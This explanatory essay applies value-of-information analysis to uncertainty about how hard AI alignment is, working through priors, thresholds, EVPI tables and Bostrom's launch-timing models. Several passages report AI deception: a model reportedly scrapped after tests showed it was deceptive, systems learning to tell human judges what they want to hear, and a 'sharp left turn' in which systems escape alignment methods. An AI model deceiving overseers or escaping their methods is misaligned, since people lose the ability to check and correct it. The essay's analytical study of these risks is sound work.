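# The expected value of perfect and sample information about how hard AI alignment is

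## What does it mean to put a value on learning how hard alignment is?

In decision analysis, the value of information is the gain a decision maker can expect from learning something before choosing what to do. An oil company pays for a seismic survey because the survey may keep it from drilling a dry hole. People deciding whether to delay the development of artificial intelligence face a similar problem with far more at stake. Researchers disagree about whether alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act as people intend, will be easy or close to impossible once the systems are much more capable than people. Years of delay would be a waste if alignment is easy, but pressing on could end in catastrophe if it is hard. Learning how hard it is therefore has some value, and decision analysis offers a way to estimate how much.

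### Easy worlds and hard worlds

Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist at OpenAI, describes alignment in *An Alien Mind* (2026) as getting an AI to "try to do the right thing" by human standards. He thinks the difficulty stems from generalisation. Developers train a system in situations they can set up and check, and people then use it in situations its developers never saw. This gap tends to widen as systems become more capable. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at the AI company Anthropic that stress-tests alignment methods, writes in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that people can correct a model's faults and try again while they can read a record of what it did and see where it went wrong. They lose that ability once a system does things too complex for them to follow.

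"Difficulty" in this debate means whether known methods would keep very capable AI aligned. They would in the easy world and would fail in the hard world. The essay *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* offers a finer scale, but two worlds are enough to show how learning the answer can have value.

Nobody knows which of the two worlds we are in, and recent statements differ widely. Staff of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about AI, more or less assume the hard world. In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) call human extinction the expected outcome of building superintelligence with anything like current methods. By contrast, Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit an AI safety job in December 2025 because he thinks current strategies will be enough, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*. In September 2026, Pachocki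 thought that no laboratory had solved alignment well enough to keep scaling up at full speed for much longer.

### Deciding about an umbrella

Decision analysis has a few basic terms for problems like this. In *The Value of Information in War*, someone with a $500 suit faces a 10% chance of heavy rain and has to decide whether to buy an umbrella. The *states* are the facts the person cannot control, here rain or no rain. The *actions* are the person's choices, here buying or not buying. A *payoff* is the result of an action in a given state. Going without an umbrella costs $500 if it rains and nothing if it stays dry. The *expected value* of an action is the average of its payoffs, weighted by the probabilities of the states, so going without an umbrella means an expected loss of $50.

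Now suppose the umbrella costs $20 and always saves the suit (all the numbers in this example are invented). The person should buy it, because a certain loss of $20 is better than an expected loss of $50 without it. Buying and not buying would be equally good if the chance of rain were 4%, since 4% of $500 is $20.

The 10% is the *prior*, the person's probability before seeing new evidence. The probability afterward is the *posterior*, which Bayes' theorem calculates from the prior and the evidence. Suppose a forecaster predicts rain on 80% of the days that turn out wet and 20% of the days that stay dry. Out of 1,000 days like this one, 100 are wet and 900 are dry. The forecaster predicts rain on 80 of the wet days and 180 of the dry ones, so after a prediction of rain the posterior is 80 in 260, or about 31%. After a prediction of dry weather it is 20 in 740, or just under 3%. That is below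 the break-even point of 4%, so the person is better off not buying the umbrella. The forecast is worth paying something for because it can change what the person does.

A worse forecaster predicts rain on 60% of wet days and 30% of dry ones. The same calculation puts the chance of rain at about 18% after a prediction of rain and 6% after a prediction of dry weather. The forecast is still evidence, since it changes the probability. But both probabilities are above 4%, so the person buys the umbrella either way and should pay nothing for the forecast.

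In decision analysis, information, including research results, is worth something only if it could change what someone does. The *expected value of perfect information* (EVPI) is the expected gain from learning the true state before choosing. In the umbrella example, this gain comes from saving $20 on the nine days in ten that stay dry. The *expected value of sample information* (EVSI) is the expected gain from seeing the result of an imperfect test before choosing. It is positive for the better forecaster and zero for the worse one. Both values are "expected" because the decision maker has to work them out before getting the information, while deciding whether to get it.

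### Where the idea came from

The word "sample" reflects the idea's origin in statistics. Howard Raiffa started out in Abraham Wald's statistical decision theory (Raiffa, 2002). He and Robert Schlaifer then wrote *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (Raiffa and Schlaifer, 1961), which gave managers a way to calculate the value of evidence. The book set out to apply utility and subjective probability to the economics of ordinary sampling problems, such as how many items from a batch a factory should inspect before shipping it. The textbook chapter *Beyond Bayesian inference* credits them with extending Bayes' theorem from revising beliefs to making decisions, including whether to acquire more evidence.

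The prior probability that alignment is hard can only be somebody's degree of belief, because there is no record of superintelligent systems from which to count how many stayed aligned. Raiffa and Schlaifer's methods accept such subjective probabilities as inputs.

Ronald Howard of Stanford set out the general theory of the value of information in his 1966 paper "Information Value Theory". He objected that Claude Shannon's theory of communication measures the information in a message only by how improbable the message was. By that measure, losing everything you own on the stock market and having whale steak for supper carry the same information if they are equally probable. Howard argued that a theory that leaves out consequences cannot explain why one uncertainty matters to a decision maker and another does not. The same objection applies to measuring alignment research by how much it reduces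 uncertainty. A study might greatly narrow the range of opinion about how hard alignment is without changing anyone's plans. Another might shift the probability by only a few points and still be very valuable, because the shift carries it past the break-even point where a different plan becomes better.

Hubinger's own estimates include an example of the less useful kind of learning. In early 2024 he gave a 5–10% chance that simply training ever larger models to predict text would produce catastrophic misalignment. By late 2025, after a great deal of such scaling, he had lowered this to 1–5%. But he had never expected most of the danger to come from this source, and the research he recommends addresses other dangers.

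### Why the same evidence can support different choices

Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, reports in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) that successive Claude models improved during 2025 in automated audits, in which one AI agent tries to draw misbehaviour out of the model and a second AI system judges the result. He wrote in January 2026 that he had never been more optimistic, although he still counts the alignment of superhuman models as unsolved. Hubinger, also at Anthropic, agrees that current models are pretty well aligned, but he thinks this does little to rule out a hard world. People can still check what today's models do, so he wouldn't expect alignment to be very hard yet. He doubts that these results would differ much between a hard world and an easy one, just as a forecast is little help in deciding whether to take an umbrella if it is similar on wet and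 dry days.

People also disagree about payoffs. Garriga-Alonso argues that developers can fail at alignment many times and learn from each failure, as engineers do when a bridge falls. Bensinger and colleagues think that building a misaligned superintelligence would be lethal. Even if both sides gave the hard world a 10% probability, they would disagree about what to do, since a 10% chance of a setback that engineers can repair is tolerable and a 10% chance of extinction is not. Delay also has both benefits and drawbacks. Pachocki sees the need for defences against other people's AI as the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly, but he hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common. So a person who has seen all the test results could reasonably want to carry on, slow down or stop, depending on their prior and how bad they think each mistake would be.

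Test results sometimes settle a decision. The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible* reports that OpenAI scrapped the model it had planned to release as GPT-6.1 Astra after tests showed that it was deceptive and otherwise misaligned. How hard alignment is as a whole affects much larger decisions than whether to release one model, and some people think the question deserves its own research.

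### The case for studying difficulty first

Most alignment research looks for solutions. *Understanding how hard alignment is may be the most important research direction right now* (Aron, 2023), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that finding out how hard the problem is may matter more in the short term. Aron describes the post as rough and is only 60% confident that its claims are largely correct. Still, it makes a fairly complete value-of-information argument, though it doesn't call it that.

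Aron needed a measure of difficulty and took a ratio, under the name "alignment tax":

alignment tax = (years to build aligned AGI if humanity builds no AGI until it is more than 95% confident that it is safe) ÷ (years to build AGI in the world as it is today)

AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do whatever people can do. "Alignment tax" usually has a broader meaning, which the EA Forum's *alignment tax* page gives as the extra cost of making AI aligned compared with making unaligned AI. In Aron's version, a tax of 1 means safety takes no additional time. If AGI were ten years away, a tax of 1.5 would mean waiting fifteen years, and a tax of 2 would mean twenty.

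Aron then placed the camps on this scale. A shrinking group of machine-learning researchers dismissed the problem, which implies a tax of about 1. Leading laboratories such as DeepMind and OpenAI seemed to treat it as real but tractable, which Aron put at about 1.1 to 1.5. Many researchers at places like the Machine Intelligence Research Institute gave substantial probability to a tax of 2 or more, with a long tail of much higher values. Aron inferred these figures from each camp's general outlook in 2023, not from a survey.

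The ratio depends on how far away AGI is, and this has become more important since then. Suppose making AGI safe would take five extra years of work. If AGI is twenty years away, the tax is 25 ÷ 20, or 1.25. If AGI is two years away, the tax is 7 ÷ 2, or 3.5, even though the technical problem is the same. Because of the 95% condition, the tax also depends on how hard it is to check that a method works. If known methods work, this is an easy world in the sense defined above, but the tax could still be high because nobody could show that they work.

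Aron called much of the uncertainty Knightian, after the economist Frank Knight, meaning that nobody has solid grounds for attaching probabilities to it. This is a problem for decision analysis, which requires a prior. The umbrella example suggests a partial solution, since the buyer only needed to know whether the chance of rain was above 4%, not its exact value.

The most contestable step in the argument is that finding out how hard alignment is may be much easier than solving it. Aron reasoned that it can be fairly easy to establish that a problem is very hard. Researchers could sharpen the theories that predict trouble, such as the theory that good behaviour in training will fail to carry over to new situations, until they made predictions about systems weaker than people. They could then test those predictions. If alignment were extremely hard, the failures might even be easier to demonstrate.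 Aron distinguished this from the claim that it would be easy to test whether a particular solution was good enough, and accepted that a given method might fail only around the point where AI overtakes people.

Aron also conceded that earlier attempts to find testable disagreements between the camps had not gone well, and later work gives more reason for doubt. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that nobody can directly measure the alignment of a sufficiently advanced AI. Researchers have to study stand-ins, such as honesty tests or models deliberately built to misbehave, and then judge how far the results apply to the system they care about. Those judgements may share the same mistakes, because the studies behind them share methods and assumptions. Aron's distinction still holds in principle, since a theory of why alignment fails might be testable even when a finished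 system is not. In practice, both kinds of research have to reason from systems people can check to systems they cannot, and Hubinger thinks today's good results tell us least when we make that inference.

The argument is stronger when applied to policy. If everyone knew that alignment was easy, with more than a 95% chance of success, Aron saw a strong case for continuing to build AGI, given the other existential risks humanity faces over the next century. If everyone knew it was hard, Aron thought existing approaches would be "suicidal" and the only option left would be a long-term halt to development, which he considered too risky to aim for while the question was open. Aron also wanted the evidence to be clear enough to convince the labs and governments that would have to coordinate. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) includes a similar step in its plan for a single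 large AGI programme, which would gather evidence on the difficulty of alignment early enough to halt if it was not on track.

The post calls this research the most important direction but doesn't give the estimates needed to rank it against work on solutions, namely how bad each wrong choice would be and how often a study of difficulty would give the wrong answer. The value of the research also depends on the default plan. When Aron wrote, the default was to carry on, so nearly all the benefit lay in discovering that alignment is hard while there was still time to stop. For someone who already favours slowing down, as Pachocki does, the discovery that would change the plan is that alignment is easy.

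## How much would it be worth to know the answer for certain?

Like the umbrella problem, a simple version of the alignment problem has two states, two actions and a payoff for each combination. The states are the easy world and the hard world. The actions are *proceeding*, which means building very capable AI with existing alignment methods, and *delaying*, which means waiting some years while researchers look for better ones. The payoffs in this base example are made-up points, chosen to keep the arithmetic easy.

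| | Easy world | Hard world |
|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 100 | 0 |
| Delay | 80 | 60 |

Proceeding in the easy world brings the benefits of AI soonest, so it gets the top score. Proceeding in the hard world ends in catastrophe, which scores 0. Delay scores 80 in the easy world because people wait years for benefits, such as new medicines, that they could safely have had at once. In the hard world it scores only 60 because the search for methods that work may be long and may fail.

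The points should measure how much each outcome matters to whoever is deciding. *When do we need more data?*, a primer for ecologists by Canessa, Guillera-Arroita and colleagues (2015), assumes a risk-neutral decision maker who takes the action with the highest expected value, but notes that the payoffs can reflect other attitudes to risk. Someone who dreads catastrophe more than the table suggests can use the same method with a lower number in the top right-hand cell.

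### Where the best choice changes

If p is the probability of the hard world, proceeding has an expected value of 100 × (1 − p), and delaying has an expected value of 80 × (1 − p) + 60 × p. At p = 0.1 these are 90 and 78, so proceeding is better. At p = 0.5 they are 50 and 70, so delaying is better.

The quickest way to find the point where the answer changes is to look at the mistakes. Someone who proceeds in the hard world gets 0 when delaying would have given them 60, so their loss from a wrong choice is 60. Someone who delays in the easy world gets 80 when they could have had 100, a loss of 20. Proceeding therefore has an expected loss of 60 × p, and delaying has an expected loss of 20 × (1 − p). The two are equal at the threshold probability:

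threshold = (loss from delaying in the easy world) ÷ (sum of the two losses) = 20 ÷ (20 + 60) = 0.25

Proceeding is the better choice if the probability that alignment is hard is below 25%, and delaying is better if it is above 25%. Someone who thinks there is a 30% chance that alignment is hard should delay, even though they think it is more than twice as likely to be easy. The loss from proceeding wrongly is three times the loss from delaying wrongly, so proceeding is better only if alignment is more than three times as likely to be easy as hard.

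Doctors have a version of this formula for deciding whether to treat a patient who may be ill. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) presents Pauker and Kassirer's threshold model. In that model, a doctor with no further test to run should treat if the probability of disease is above 1 ÷ (1 + B/H), where B is the benefit of treating someone who has the disease and H is the harm of treating someone who doesn't. If the hard world is the disease and delay is the treatment, B is 60 and H is 20, so the threshold is 1 ÷ (1 + 3), or 0.25 again.

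Djulbegovic and colleagues also warn that the formula works only if the probability and the payoffs are independent. They aren't if a doctor defines the disease by the outcome the treatment should prevent. If the "disease" is a second blood clot and the drug is meant to prevent second clots, the doctor counts the clot twice, once in the probability and once in the payoff. It is easy to make a similar mistake with AI by using a forecast of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe as p, the chance that known methods would fail if people relied on them. The forecast already includes a guess about whether anyone will delay.

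### What certainty adds

Suppose the decision maker could learn for certain which world they were in before choosing. They would proceed in the easy world, for 100 points, and delay in the hard world, for 60. If p is 0.2, they would expect 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 60 = 92 points. Without the information, they would proceed, because the expected value of proceeding is 80 points and that of delaying is 76. The EVPI is therefore 92 − 80 = 12 points.

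Canessa and colleagues write the general formula, for any number of states and actions, as

EVPI = E[max V(a, s)] − max E[V(a, s)]

where V(a, s) is the payoff of action a in state s, E is the expected value over the states, and "max" picks the best action. Both terms contain the same two operations in opposite orders. With perfect information, the decision maker finds out the state and then picks the best action for it. Without it, they have to pick a single action and live with it in every state.

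Their worked example concerns a threatened species of frog with 100 animals at one site. Managers could move 50 of them to a new site, which would raise the total to 135 in ten years if the new site is free of a deadly fungus and cut it to 55 if the fungus is there. With even odds on the fungus, moving the frogs gives an expected 95 animals and leaving them alone gives 100, so the managers should leave them alone. If they knew in advance whether the fungus was there, they would move the frogs only when it was absent, and could expect 117.5 animals. The EVPI is the difference between 117.5 and 100, or 17.5 frogs.

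With two states and two actions the formula becomes much simpler. In the base example, perfect information is worth 100 × (1 − p) + 60 × p. Subtracting the value of proceeding leaves 60 × p, and subtracting the value of delaying leaves 20 × (1 − p). The formula requires subtracting whichever plan is better, which leaves the smaller remainder:

EVPI = the smaller of 60 × p and 20 × (1 − p)

These are the expected losses from the two plans, so the EVPI is the expected loss of the plan the decision maker would have followed anyway. *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* (Jackson, Johnson and colleagues, 2021) explains it similarly, by imagining that the decision maker learns the truth in many alternative realities with different true states. Whenever the truth changes the plan, the decision maker gains the difference in value between the new action and the old one.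 The EVPI is the average gain across all these realities, and it is the most that new information can be expected to bring.

### How EVPI changes with the prior

The same calculation for five priors gives these values in points.

| Probability of the hard world | Proceed | Delay | With perfect information | EVPI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 95 | 79 | 98 | 3 |
| 0.2 | 80 | 76 | 92 | 12 |
| 0.25 | 75 | 75 | 90 | 15 |
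| 0.4 | 60 | 72 | 84 | 12 |
| 0.75 | 25 | 65 | 70 | 5 |

EVPI rises in a straight line from zero at p = 0 to a peak of 15 at the threshold, then falls in a gentler straight line to zero at p = 1. It rises at first because the person is proceeding, and a higher probability of the hard world makes that more likely to be a serious mistake. Above the threshold they are delaying, which is more likely to be right as the probability increases, so EVPI falls.

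At the peak, where the person's probability is 0.25, the two plans are equally good, but the expected loss from choosing without knowing the answer is highest. Proceeding carries a one-in-four chance of losing 60 points, and delaying carries a three-in-four chance of losing 20, so the expected loss is 15 points either way. The frog example follows the same pattern. The managers' threshold is 35 ÷ 80, or about 0.44, and Canessa and colleagues find that information is worth most at almost exactly that probability.

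People who are nearly sure how hard alignment is have little to gain from knowing for certain, because the answer would probably confirm what they already plan to do. Someone who puts the probability that alignment is hard at 0.05 expects to learn that it is easy 19 times out of 20, and would then proceed as planned. The whole EVPI of 3 points comes from the one time in 20 when they learn that it is hard and avoid catastrophe by changing their plans.

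The EVPI is 12 at both 0.2 and 0.4. Someone at 0.2 plans to proceed and has a 20% chance of learning something that saves 60 points. Someone at 0.4 plans to delay and has a 60% chance of learning something that saves 20. The answer would keep them from opposite mistakes, which matters once the evidence is imperfect, because a study might be better at detecting one world than the other.

If nobody can defend a particular value of p, as Aron suggested when he called the uncertainty Knightian, the peak is still informative. *The Maximum Possible EVPI*, a short note, shows that the highest EVPI across all priors is an upper limit on the EVPI at any one of them. In the two-by-two case, the peak is the product of the two losses divided by their sum, here 60 × 20 ÷ 80 = 15. People who accept the payoffs in the base example can therefore disagree about p and still agree that certainty is worth at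 most 15 points. The peak is always lower than the smaller loss, which matters when one loss is enormous.

Only the losses enter the formula, so adding 50 points to every payoff does not change the EVPI. Doubling every payoff doubles both losses and therefore every EVPI in the table, so certainty at p = 0.2 becomes worth 24 points. This matches the intuition that information matters more when more is at stake. The threshold stays at 0.25 because it depends on the ratio of the losses.

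The intuition is less reliable when the stakes rise on one side only. Suppose catastrophe scores −60 instead of 0, so that proceeding in the hard world loses 120. The threshold falls to 20 ÷ 140, or about 0.14. Someone at 0.05 still proceeds, and their EVPI doubles from 3 to 6. Someone at 0.4 was already delaying, so they would not incur the larger loss, and their EVPI stays at 12.

### Launching superintelligence now or never

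With realistic stakes, the threshold can fall almost anywhere. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom measures the stakes in years of life and gets a very high threshold. His simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. Without superintelligence, he assumes that people alive today would live another 40 years on average, roughly the gap between global life expectancy at birth (73) and the median age (a little over 30). If the launch goes well, he supposes that medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it goes badly, everyone dies at once.

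A launch with a risk of x therefore gives (1 − x) × 1,400 expected years, which is more than 40 as long as x is below about 97%. In the base example's terms, launching in the hard world loses 40 years and never launching in the easy world loses 1,360, so the threshold is 1,360 ÷ 1,400, or about 0.97. Bostrom compares the choice to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. The threshold is high for the same reason that such surgery can be worthwhile, which is that people who are going to die anyway have little to lose compared with what they might gain.

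Bostrom doesn't calculate an EVPI for this model, but his figures are enough to do so if x measures ignorance about which world we are in. If x measured pure chance, like a coin nobody has tossed yet, no study could reveal the answer. At a risk of 20%, launching gives 1,120 expected life-years per person. Perfect information would add 0.2 × 40 = 8 life-years, or less than 1%, by sparing people a fatal launch in the hard world. At the threshold risk of 97%, it would add about 39.

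Eight years is a fifth of the average person's remaining life without superintelligence, though it is small next to 1,120. To decide how much to spend on research, Jackson and colleagues advise multiplying the benefit per person by the number of people the decision affects. For eight billion people, that comes to 64 billion life-years.

Because the stakes are lopsided, certainty is worth far more to someone who is 99% sure that a launch would kill everyone than to someone who puts the risk at 1%, though both are equally close to certain. The pessimist plans never to launch, so a 1% chance of learning that a launch is safe is worth 0.01 × 1,360, or about 14 life-years. Under these payoffs, that is more than the answer is worth to someone who puts the risk at 20%.

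The value of the prize affects EVPI much less than it affects the threshold. In one variant, Bostrom supposes that superintelligence would extend life expectancy from 40 years to only 60, which lowers the threshold to a third. At a risk of 20%, the EVPI is still 8 life-years, because the person would launch with either prize value, and perfect information could at most save the 40 years they already had.

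The threshold depends on assumptions that Bostrom varies later in the paper. He notes that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately, which suggests that 1,400 years are not worth 35 times as much to them as 40. People may also care less about years that lie far in the future. At a discount rate of 3% a year, 40 years of life expectancy shrinks to about 18 discounted years and 1,400 shrinks to about 33, which puts the threshold near 44%, less than half that of the simple model. The tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* are consistent with this. With that discount rate and no progress in safety, launching at once is best at a risk of 20% and never launching is best at 50%.

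### When waiting makes a launch safer

Hardly anyone who wants to slow down is proposing to give up superintelligence for good, so "now or never" leaves out the choice that most people argue about. Bostrom's next model lets the launch happen at any time, while safety research reduces the risk by a fixed percentage each year. If people launch after t years, their expected remaining life is

E(t) = 40 × (1 − e^(−t/40)) + e^(−t/40) × (1 − risk at time t) × 1,400

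The first part is the life they can expect before the launch. The second is the chance of surviving until then, times the chance that the launch goes well, times the 1,400 years that follow. Waiting lowers the risk, but about 2.5% of people die in each year of waiting.

If the risk is 20% and research cuts it by a tenth each year, a year's delay lowers it by about 2 percentage points. But 2.5% of people die during that year and lose an 80% chance of a good outcome, which lowers the average person's chance by 2 points. The gain and the loss nearly cancel, and the best delay in Bostrom's table is only 8.1 months. If the risk starts at 50%, the first year lowers it by about 5 points, and the best delay is 9.4 years. By his formula, that delay raises life expectancy from 700 years to about 910.

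If the launch date can be chosen, it is best to launch once the risk falls below a certain threshold. When research cuts the risk by 10% a year, that threshold is about 19%. It was 97% in the now-or-never model, which has the same payoffs, so nearly all of that tolerance for risk came from leaving out the option of waiting. Faster progress lowers the threshold, to about 3% if research halves the risk every year, but the wait is then short because the risk falls so quickly. When progress is very slow, waiting gains little, and Bostrom finds that an early launch is best unless the starting risk is very high.

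Information is also much more valuable when the launch can be delayed. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a hard world, where an immediate launch would certainly kill everyone but the risk then falls by 10% a year, and an 80% chance of an easy world, where launching is safe. Someone who doesn't know which world they are in should wait eight months, and can expect about 1,121 life-years. Someone who knows would launch immediately in the easy world and expect 1,400 life-years, or wait about 16 years in the hard one and expect about 778. Their average is about 1,276, so by this arithmetic the EVPI is about 155 life-years per person, compared with 8 in the now-or-never model. Most of the value of learning that alignment is hard comes from being able to reduce the risk before launching, so if safety work cut the risk by only 1% a year, the EVPI would be about 39.

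Bostrom also considers imperfect information, in a version where nobody knows how dangerous the first system capable of general intelligence will be. Its risk could be any of seven values from 1% to 99%, all equally likely. Each time safety work has cut the risk by another fifth, developers run a test, which the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. They do best by basing the launch date on the test results, launching early if the tests go well and holding back if they don't. Testing improves the expected result in every scenario he tries, but only slightly in percentage terms. He attributes the small gain largely to his assumption that the tests are infrequent and not very sensitive.

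He also expects safety research to go fastest just after such a system exists, when researchers can study it directly. He therefore favours moving quickly to that point and then pausing for months or a few years, which he summarises as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". But a pause requires cooperation, and he lists many ways it could backfire, including by driving the work to less careful developers.

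In the base example, a delay that fails in this way might score 30 in the hard world instead of 60. The loss from proceeding there would fall to 30, and the threshold would rise to 20 ÷ 50, or 0.4, so someone at p = 0.3 would be right to proceed. The EVPI at 0.2 would halve to 6 points, because delaying after learning that alignment is hard would help only half as much.

### Counting future generations

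All these life-years belong to people alive now. Bostrom calls this a person-affecting perspective, as opposed to an impersonal one, which also counts everyone who might live later. He left the impersonal analysis for another time, and says that his models do not by themselves support any particular policy. He also notes that an earlier paper of his, which took the impersonal perspective, concluded instead that even very long delays can be best if they make extinction less likely.

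Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, thinks that leaving out future people is a serious fault in a paper policymakers may read. He objects that many people care about what happens after their deaths, and guesses that hardly anyone would accept even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse in return for a thousand-year life. He also wants most of the world's population to consent before anyone launches, which no comparison of expected life-years can satisfy. His guess about people's preferences may be right, but he offers no survey evidence for it. His objection about future people is stronger, because counting them changes the threshold so much.

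Haggstrom recalls that in 2013 Bostrom himself valued cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point at no less than a hundred million human lives. This implies that extinction would be a loss of at least 10 million billion lives, over a million times the number of people alive today. If the loss from proceeding in the hard world were a million times larger than in the base example, and the loss from an unnecessary delay stayed at 20, the threshold would be about one in three million. Practically everyone should then delay, and only learning that alignment is easy could change their plans. At p = 0.2, learning for certain whether alignment is easy or hard would be worth 16 points. However large the loss from a catastrophe, the EVPI would stay below 20, the loss from an unnecessary delay.

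That calculation understates the case for going ahead, because delay also puts the future at risk. While it waits, humanity might destroy itself in some other way that an aligned superintelligence might have prevented. Suppose, again only for illustration, that delay has a 1% chance of ending in extinction from another cause and otherwise leads to a safe launch. Then delaying in the easy world loses 1% of the future, proceeding in the hard world loses 99% of it, and the threshold is 1%.

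Bostrom's timing formula gives a similar answer if the yearly risk of extinction from other causes replaces the yearly death rate. The impersonal view is concerned with whether humanity survives until the launch, even if individual people die before then. If the extinction risk from other causes is 0.1% a year and research still cuts the danger from AI by a tenth each year, people should wait until that danger falls to about 1%. Starting from 20%, that takes 29 years instead of eight months.

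Certainty is worth a great deal on this view, even to people who are already delaying. At p = 0.2 and with a 1% risk from delay, there is an 80% chance of learning that alignment is easy and so avoiding that risk, which saves 0.8% of the future in expectation. On Bostrom's 2013 figure, that is at least 80 trillion lives. This estimate is as uncertain as the number of people who will ever live, and someone who counts only the living has no reason to accept it. But even a person who gives the future a small fraction of that weight would have a threshold much nearer 1% than 97%.

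## What changes with more levels of difficulty and more options?

The base example has a single hard world, which covers every case in which known methods would fail. In some of those cases a few years of work would produce better methods, and in others no amount of work would. The two kinds of case call for different plans, but the score of 60 for delaying in the hard world averages over them. The example also leaves out some actions, such as a company slowing down and spending more on safety without stopping, or governments trying to stop everyone.

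### Scales of difficulty

Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, drew up an informal scale of how hard alignment might be. It runs from trivial, through about as hard as building a steam engine, flying the Apollo missions or solving P versus NP (a famous open problem in computer science), to impossible. Sammy Martin's *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* turns this scale into ten levels, each defined by the kind of work that would be enough to align very capable AI.

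| Level | What would be enough |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing special, because systems do the common-sense version of what people ask |
| 2 | Careful training on human feedback |
| 3 | Constitutional AI, in which an AI system supplies much of the feedback |
| 4 | Scalable oversight, in which AI tools help people judge work they could not judge unaided |
| 5 | Scalable oversight that aligned AI systems help to improve through their own research |
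| 6 | Oversight that also looks inside a system for signs of deception |
| 7 | Dangerous experiments on contained systems that defeat the methods above |
| 8 | A theory, worked out in advance, of how AI systems generalise |
| 9 | A replacement for deep learning, the approach behind today's AI |
| 10 | Nothing, because alignment is impossible |

Above level 3 on the difficulty scale, Martin assumes that good behaviour is no longer good evidence of alignment, because a system that earns perfect ratings from human judges has probably learned to tell them what they want to hear. Above level 7, he assumes a "sharp left turn", an idea he takes from Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In this scenario, systems suddenly become able to escape every earlier alignment method, so experiments on weaker systems no longer help.

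The levels are only a ranking, and Martin suspects that the steps from 5 to 6 and from 7 to 8 are especially large, so averaging the levels makes no sense. Someone torn between level 2 and level 10 should not plan for level 6, which they think is unlikely.

Where a person places the world on this scale also depends on what they want alignment to achieve. Martin only requires a method that works on systems powerful enough to reduce the danger from all other AI systems, for instance by doing safety research or strengthening defences against cyberattacks. Jan Leike sets a similar goal in *Alignment is not solved*: building a model that is as good as people at alignment research and that they can trust to do it. Someone who requires a method that works for any superintelligence, however capable, will rate the same problem as harder.

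A follow-up, *How difficult is AI Alignment?* (2024), sketches four opinions as probability curves over the difficulty levels. The curve for many AI companies is highest at the easy end, with some chance of extreme difficulty. The curve for many safety organisations is more spread out, and the curve for people who want a pause is highest at the hard end. Some alignment researchers have a curve with two peaks. The curves are illustrations, not survey results, but they lead to different research plans. People who expect an easy problem should improve the methods just beyond current practice and work upwards. People who expect a very hard one should perhaps skip those methods, since refining a technique that will eventually fail could hide faults and make AI more capable in the meantime.

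Knowing how hard alignment is would be valuable because different levels of difficulty can call for conflicting actions. Martin points out that work necessary in an easy scenario can be dangerous in a hard one, and that the options would be far simpler if people knew which scenario they faced.

### Anthropic's three scenarios

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) divides the range of difficulty into three scenarios and gives a strategy for each. In the optimistic scenario, existing techniques such as training on human feedback are already largely sufficient, and the main dangers are misuse, automation and shifts in international power. Anthropic's alignment work would then mostly bring useful applications sooner, and the company might turn to helping policymakers.

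In the intermediate scenario, catastrophe is a real possibility but enough focused work can prevent it. Anthropic would try to find safe ways to train powerful systems and get other developers to adopt them. At the easier end, it expected to make progress by refining constitutional AI. At the harder end, it considered mechanistic interpretability, the study of what neural networks compute, its most promising approach.

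In the pessimistic scenario, nobody can control a system much more capable than people, so nobody should build one. Anthropic would collect evidence that safety techniques cannot prevent disaster and "sound the alarm" so that the world's institutions could act. If the problem were nearly hopeless, the company suggested halting AI progress while safety research continued.

Anthropic gave no probabilities for these scenarios. It said that people should assume they may be in a pessimistic scenario until they have sufficient evidence that they aren't, because the signs of one may be sudden and hard to spot. It also listed finding out which scenario we are in among its top priorities.

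The essay was still on Anthropic's website in July 2026, with no notice of revision. Evan Hubinger wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* that his view was still close to the one Olah had drawn for Anthropic. He thought an Apollo-sized problem was still very possible, but was somewhat sceptical that alignment would be as hard as P versus NP.

The company's strategy has changed more than its scenarios. In 2023 it considered a halt only for the worst cases, and it worried that too much caution would leave safety researchers studying outdated models. In September 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies improve their models more slowly, without halting training, so that safety work could keep up. He thinks this would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to act coherently in the world or deceive people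 much, and he compares studying their alignment then to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can learn much more from today's models, in his view, and he believes that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

### Three levels and three options

A slightly larger model, with three levels of difficulty, can represent this choice. The easy level corresponds to Martin's levels 1 to 3 and Anthropic's optimistic scenario, the middle level corresponds to levels 4 to 7 and the intermediate scenario, and the very hard level corresponds to levels 8 to 10 and the pessimistic scenario. Suppose the three levels have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The middle and very hard levels replace the hard world of the base example, with a total probability of 0.5.

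The options are to proceed as now, to proceed carefully (slowly, with heavy safety work), or to halt. The payoffs are again made-up points.

| | Easy (0.5) | Middle (0.3) | Very hard (0.2) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed as now | 100 | 30 | 0 | 59 |
| Proceed carefully | 90 | 75 | 20 | 71.5 |
| Halt | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Best option if the level is known | 100 | 75 | 50 | 82.5 |

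Proceeding carefully lowers the score slightly at the easy level, where the extra work is unnecessary. It raises the score a lot at the middle level, where the work usually succeeds, but not much at the very hard level, where it usually fails. Halting scores 50 at every level because the difficulty of aligning a system doesn't matter if nobody builds it.

Without information, proceeding carefully is best, with an expected value of 71.5. Perfect information raises the expected value to 82.5, so the EVPI is 11 points. Five of those points come from the 50% chance of learning that alignment is easy and gaining 10 points by speeding up. The other 6 come from the 20% chance of learning that it is very hard and gaining 30 points by halting. Learning that alignment is at the middle level adds nothing, because proceeding carefully is already the best plan at that level.

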